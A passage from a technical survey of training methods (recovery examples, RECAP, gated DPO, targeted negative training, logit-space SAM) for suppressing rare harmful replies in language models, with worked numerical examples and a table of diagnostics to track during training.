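| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% → 16.4% | 73.0 → 72.7 |

Bach and colleagues compared their method with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the easiest model to protect. Recovery examples reduced the harmful share to 0.8%, and Bach and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.5%. The small difference gives a developer little reason to choose the more complicated method, which needs the base model as well as the chat model.

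### Reinforcement learning from a supplied opening

A developer can also supply the opening and let the model write the rest. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with models that reason before they answer. When the researchers started Qwen3-4B's reasoning with 200 words from a less safe model, its share of safe answers fell from 95.2% to 76.7%.

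Their method, RECAP, starts some of the training replies with flawed reasoning of this kind, lets the model continue, and rewards the final answer. The loss includes only the tokens after the supplied text. For harmless requests, the supplied reasoning leans towards refusing, so the model also has to learn when to go ahead and help. On two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, RECAP raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, compared with similar reinforcement learning without the supplied reasoning. The helpfulness score on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse rose by 7.8%, and mathematical ability did not drop.

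Supplying the opening removes the factor of 0.0008 from the gradient, but the gradient still depends on whether the model almost always recovers or almost always fails from there. RECAP discards a prompt if every reply in its group fails, so it would discard nearly every prompt for a model that recovers only once in a million attempts. The developer would have to train such a model on recovery examples first and could switch to reinforcement learning once some of its continuations recover.

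### Using recovery training on a rare reply

None of these experiments measured whether recovery training makes a naturally rare harmful reply rarer. The closest evidence is Qi and colleagues' test with varied sampling settings, where the model had to produce the harmful opening itself. But half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, which may have made harmful openings less likely without teaching the model to recover.

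A developer who has caught a few harmful replies can turn each one into many recovery examples by cutting it at random points after the opening and adding a refusal the model already tends to produce. The training data should also include harmless requests whose answers begin with "Sure" and continue normally. Without them, the model might learn to break off any reply that starts that way. AlpacaEval and MMLU aren't designed to reveal this problem, so the developer needs a separate test for it.

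Measuring this effect takes far fewer samples than measuring the overall harmful rate. The developer supplies the opening, samples a hundred continuations and has the judge count the harmful ones. If the share falls from 100% to 5%, the total rate should fall about twentyfold, provided the opening has become no more likely. The developer can check that directly from the softmax output. The judge should read the whole reply, including the supplied opening, because a model that recovers after 100 tokens may already have given the dangerous part of the answer.

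## Modifying the penalty to limit squeezing, and what to watch during the run

Recovery examples teach the model to return to a safe reply after a harmful opening. A developer who also penalises the stored reply can limit squeezing by first making that reply more likely, weakening the penalty on very unlikely text, limiting changes to the probabilities of other outputs, or changing how the optimiser computes each update.

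### Making the rejected response likelier first

Squeezing lowers the probability of other outputs most when the penalised text is rare, so Ren and Sutherland raised the probability of the rejected response before penalising it. In their "extended" fine-tuning, they trained the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses with the ordinary loss, while the baseline model trained only on the chosen responses. They fine-tuned each model for two epochs, then gave both the same DPO training and asked ChatGPT and Claude 3 which model's responses were better.

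| Epochs of DPO | Extended model wins, ChatGPT judging | Extended model wins, Claude judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the extended model is slightly worse because it has just learned to write the responses that people liked less. After four epochs, both judges prefer it, though Claude's preference is much less clear. The log-probabilities also suggest weaker squeezing. Other responses lose probability more slowly than in the baseline, and the model's top tokens become less likely when DPO begins.

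Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found that the same method helped less on Pythia-410M, a small open model. Chosen responses lost 12.2 nats after extended fine-tuning and 11.9 without it. The method helped a little with unrelated responses, which lost 20.3 nats instead of 27.6.

In ordinary preference data the rejected response is often a reasonable answer, and Ren and Sutherland intend the extra fine-tuning to make it and similar responses more likely. If the rejected response is harmful, the same step trains the model to comply with harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed that a few updates can be enough. DPO would then have to undo a general willingness to comply by penalising particular replies, and paraphrases of those replies could remain more likely than they were before the extra fine-tuning.

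The harmful opening would also have to become much more likely before the squeezing stopped. In the first four-token example, penalising "Sure" lowers the probability of "Sorry" whenever "Sure" has a probability below about 0.37, assuming that the other tokens keep their relative proportions. At that threshold, the model would comply with more than a third of these requests, and the only benefit would be to stop one refusal opening from losing probability to another.

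Neither set of results establishes how much harmful behaviour would remain after the DPO stage. Ren and Sutherland's win rates measure which response a judge prefers, and Mouiche and Bahi leave safety evaluation to future work. Having the model rewrite the text after the harmful opening is a safer way to get negative examples that it is more likely to produce.

### Weakening the penalty on very unlikely text

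Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected term in DPO by a gate g:

L = −log σ(β d(chosen) − βg d(rejected)), with g = σ(α(s − τ))

Here s measures how probable the rejected response's tokens currently are, using either their geometric mean or their 10th percentile. When s is well above the threshold τ, the gate g is close to 1 and the loss is nearly ordinary DPO. As s falls below τ, g decreases, and α controls how quickly. Training treats g as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. g never reaches zero. With Mouiche and Bahi's settings, its lowest value is 0.7% for the geometric mean and 44% for the percentile.

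The table gives the change in log-probability, in nats, for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO, an earlier method, gives the two d values fixed targets.

| Method | Rejected | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −26.4 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Cal-DPO | −6.7 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | −7.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | −7.6 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

The gate protects the chosen and unrelated responses, but the rejected response's log-probability falls by only 7.3 nats instead of 26.4. Mouiche and Bahi argue that pushing an already unlikely response further down teaches the model little about preferences. That is reasonable if the response is merely worse than another, but if it is harmful, the developer may want the further suppression that the gate prevents.

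The gate slows training, and it also reduces how much unrelated responses lose for each nat that the rejected response loses, from about 1.05 nats under DPO to about 0.19 with the geometric-mean gate. One reason is that a partly closed gate leaves the push on the chosen response stronger than the push on the rejected one, so the update is closer to ordinary training on the chosen response. But the two runs also suppressed the rejected response by very different amounts. Stopping plain DPO once the rejected response has lost 7.3 nats would show how much of the benefit comes from suppressing it less.

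Across four models and two datasets, chosen responses gained probability in all eight gated runs. For some of these model and dataset pairs, plain DPO had hardly lowered that probability. With LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH, for example, the log-probability fell by only 0.06 nats. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test had only 30 prompts.

A single gate for the whole reply works badly for these rare replies. The 100-token reply that opens with "Sure" has a geometric mean token probability of 0.47 and a 10th percentile of 0.5, so either gate starts fully open even though the opening has a probability of 0.0008. A red-teamer's reply with a geometric mean of 0.02 starts with a gate of about 2%, which removes nearly all of the penalty, including the part on the harmful opening. It would make more sense to leave the opening ungated and compute a separate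 gate for each later token.

In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply a similar weight to models that take images as well as text. Their "cooling weight" is σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor)/τ), where ℓ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token. They tested it on a model with 72 billion parameters, far larger than most in this literature, though the main task was image captioning. After DPO on simple examples, the top token often had more than 80% of the probability, compared with 50% to 60% when the cooling weight was used.

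In the paper's own comparison, discarding extremely unlikely negative examples mattered more than the cooling weight, although the abstract attributes most of the improvement to the weight. Keeping those examples in the training data lowered the caption score from 142.6 to 137.4, while replacing the cooling weight with a fixed weight lowered it only to 141.5. A developer with only a few rare harmful replies can't use this filter, because it might discard all of them.

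Zhang, Cai and colleagues also add a term to the fine-tuning stage before DPO, which they describe as keeping negative responses from becoming too unlikely. As written, the term is

λ max(0, C + log p(rejected))

This term is a mild penalty that lowers the rejected response's log-probability and becomes zero once that log-probability reaches −C. Ren and Sutherland's extended fine-tuning does the reverse, making the rejected response more likely.

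### Holding other outputs in place

A developer can instead keep the penalty and add a term that protects the refusal. DPO-Positive, a 2024 method, prevents the chosen response's likelihood from falling, as Mouiche and Bahi summarise it. Cal-DPO goes further and pulls d(chosen) towards 1/(2β) and d(rejected) towards −1/(2β), which at β = 0.1 means 5 nats up and 5 nats down. These targets explain why Cal-DPO's rejected responses fell so little in the table above. On a 200-token reply, lowering each token's log-probability by 0.025 nats is enough to reach the target, which leaves the harmful opening almost as likely as before.

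These anchors hold one wording of the refusal in place and leave the rest of the distribution free to move. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, specify the whole distribution. They look for the distribution that gives the unwanted tokens zero probability and is otherwise as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. The solution is to remove the unwanted tokens and rescale the rest:

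p_new(i) = p_old(i) / (1 − p_old(unwanted)) for every other token i

In the earlier squeezing example, token A continues a harmful answer, B turns to a refusal, and D is an unusual word in the stored reply. The table compares this target with one gradient ascent step of size 1 that penalizes D.

| Token | Before | After a gradient ascent step on D | Target with D removed | Target with A and D removed |
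|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.069 | 0.0999 | 0.250 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0 |

Removing D does not change the refusal token's probability, so there is no squeezing, but the harmful continuation's probability also stays at 0.600. To change the behaviour, the developer has to flag A as well, which raises the refusal token's probability to 0.750.

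Targeted negative training generates text from the original model and labels the unwanted tokens in it. The loss measures the current model's divergence from the target distribution at each labelled token and from the original model at every other token. The method uses the full distribution at every position, whereas gradient ascent and unlikelihood use the probability of only one token.

The target solves the squeezing problem but not the fading gradient. At the first update, when the model still equals the original, the gradient of KL(target‖model) on the logits is

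p_old − p_new = w(e_y − p_old), with w = p_y/(1 − p_y)

This is exactly the unlikelihood gradient, so D gets a push weight of 0.0001. The two methods differ only from the second update on, when targeted negative training starts to pull the other tokens back to their proper shares. Another version reverses the KL divergence. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the push on D in this version about five times as large but still tiny. They also multiply the loss on flagged tokens by a coefficient and tried values up to 10,000. A value that large would give D a normal push at the start, but only if the developer applied it to rare tokens and not to likely ones.

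The main experiments used a model with 220 million parameters. In one, the model replied to online comments, and an automatic classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of its replies. The table compares methods that each cut this rate by at least 75%. BLEU measures word overlap with the original model's replies, and the last column counts repeated words and stray question marks. The first two methods also trained normally on the unflagged tokens.

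| Method | Toxic replies | BLEU | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 20 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 13.6 | 423 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,145 |
| Targeted negative training, one version | 1.0% | 60.2 | 24 |

Targeted negative training removed more toxicity and changed the replies much less. Its advantage was smaller for invented facts in news summaries, which appeared in 21% of outputs. When these were reduced by 75%, the targeted version that Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi report scored 49.2 on BLEU, compared with 50.3 for unlikelihood, but again produced fewer glitches. On a model with a billion parameters, the targeted versions changed the summaries less than the older penalties did for reductions of up to half. For larger reductions, the older penalties stayed closer to the original but garbled more text. All these rates come from greedy decoding, so the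 experiments concern behaviour that the model showed readily.

The method needs a label for every token, a copy of the original model in memory, and an extra pass through that copy at each step. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi warn that similar bad words that nobody flagged can become more common. Similarly, removing "Sure" would make "Step" slightly more likely.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi train the model to match the original model on the text after a flagged token, because this helps to preserve the original behaviour. But if the text is a stored harmful reply and the developer flags only "Sure", the loss trains the model to continue the harmful answer just as it did before. The developer should leave the positions after "Sure" out of the loss or use recovery examples there.

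### Changing how the optimiser computes the update

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a general training method that takes a small trial step in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to DPO, moving only the final layer in the trial step. This adds 2% to 3% to the training time, whereas moving every parameter nearly doubles it.

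For a penalised token, the trial step makes that token slightly more likely and the top token slightly less likely. The gradient at this flatter point raises the top token's logit by less. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, with g = p − e_y, the change in token i's logit becomes approximately

Δz_i = s(g_i − κp_i(g_i − Σ_j p_j g_j))

where κ depends on the size of the trial step. Setting κ to zero gives the usual gradient ascent update. With κ = 1 and s = 1, penalising D in the example raises A from 0.600 to 0.651 instead of 0.680, and B falls to 0.275 instead of 0.252. D itself falls by nearly the same amount. Unlike a push weight, the trial step changes the direction of the update.

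In practice the correction is probably much smaller. κ is the trial step size ρ times the length of the feature list, divided by the length of g (about 1.2 here). Luo and colleagues recommend ρ near 10^−4 or 10^−5. At 10^−4, the feature list would need a length of about 12,000 to make κ equal to 1. A list of 2,560 numbers with a typical size of 1 has a length of only about 50, which gives a κ of 0.004. Some of the measured benefit may therefore have another cause.

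Luo and colleagues tracked log-probabilities in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. Their method raised the log-probabilities of the chosen responses and stopped the most confident response from gaining, but the log-probabilities of the rejected responses also fell more slowly, so the method has the same kind of drawback as a gate. Giving ρ the wrong sign makes squeezing worse. It should be positive in standard DPO code, but negative if the developer implements the penalty as an ordinary loss with a negative learning rate.

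They also repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. The table shows how often the model refused unsafe requests, with and without the CHES filter that removes pairs of similar responses.

| Training | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with the new method | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with the CHES filter | 84.6% | 78.5% |
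| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The combination looks useful, but the test was small. All five test rates are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that it used 65 prompts. If so, the new method's advantage was three prompts over plain DPO and six when added to the filter. DPO also did far less damage here than in Razin and colleagues' run, so there was less to repair. Like theirs, this result is weak evidence about suppressing a rare harmful reply.

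### What to measure during the run

The training loss can't show whether these remedies are working. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, plain DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses by 14.5 nats, more than its gated versions did, but unrelated responses lost 27.6 nats. Ren and Sutherland checked their probe prompts every 25 updates, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues recommend similar checks to decide when to stop. A run against a few harmful replies may last only a few dozen updates, so the developer should check more often and save a checkpoint each time.

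Most of the measurements are log-probabilities conditioned on the original harmful prompt. The paraphrases are the held-out ones, and the unrelated text can be answers to other questions. The greedy measure is the log-probability of the model's top token at each position of the stored harmful reply. The same forward pass gives the entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which a gradient ascent step against D lowers from 0.90 to 0.79 nats in the example above.

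| Measurement | Success | Faded gradient | Squeezing | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected reply | Falls, including at its opening | Opening hardly moves | Falls | Falls |
| Paraphrases of it | Fall too | Hardly move | Mostly fall, but likely ones can rise | Can rise |
| Chosen refusal | Steady or rises | Hardly moves | Falls unless it was already the top choice | Falls |
| Unrelated text | Roughly steady | Hardly moves | Falls | Varies |
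| Greedy tokens | Turn towards refusal | Hardly move | Same tokens, now likelier | Can fall or change |
| Entropy | Little change on harmless prompts | Little change | Falls | Can rise |
| Next step | Sample replies and judge them | Find out why the push is weak | See which token gained | See which replies gained |

If the gradient has faded, the developer should log the push weight at the harmful opening to find the cause. If the weight is low from the first update, the cause is probably an objective such as unlikelihood, and the developer can switch to DPO or NPO. If the weight starts high and then collapses under DPO or NPO, the cause is probably a long reply, and the developer can truncate the reply soon after its opening. With a gated loss, the gate may have closed.

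Squeezing at the first token is often harmless. But if the token that gained probability continues a harmful answer, the developer should go back to the last good checkpoint, stop penalising the rare words that caused the squeezing, and train on a refusal at that position instead.

If the probability of the chosen refusal falls, the model may be refusing less often, or it may be refusing in other words. The developer should sample replies to find out which before changing anything. If refusals of all kinds have become rarer, a good first step is to remove pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are similar. The next is to add a standard supervised loss term on the chosen refusal.

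Real runs can match two columns at once. In Mouiche and Bahi's plain DPO run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 nats, which alone would count as displacement. But the log-probability of the greedy tokens rose by 5.9 nats while that of unrelated text collapsed, so squeezing probably caused much of the fall. Averages can also hide the prompts that matter most, so the developer should look separately at any prompt whose greedy reply was harmful before training.
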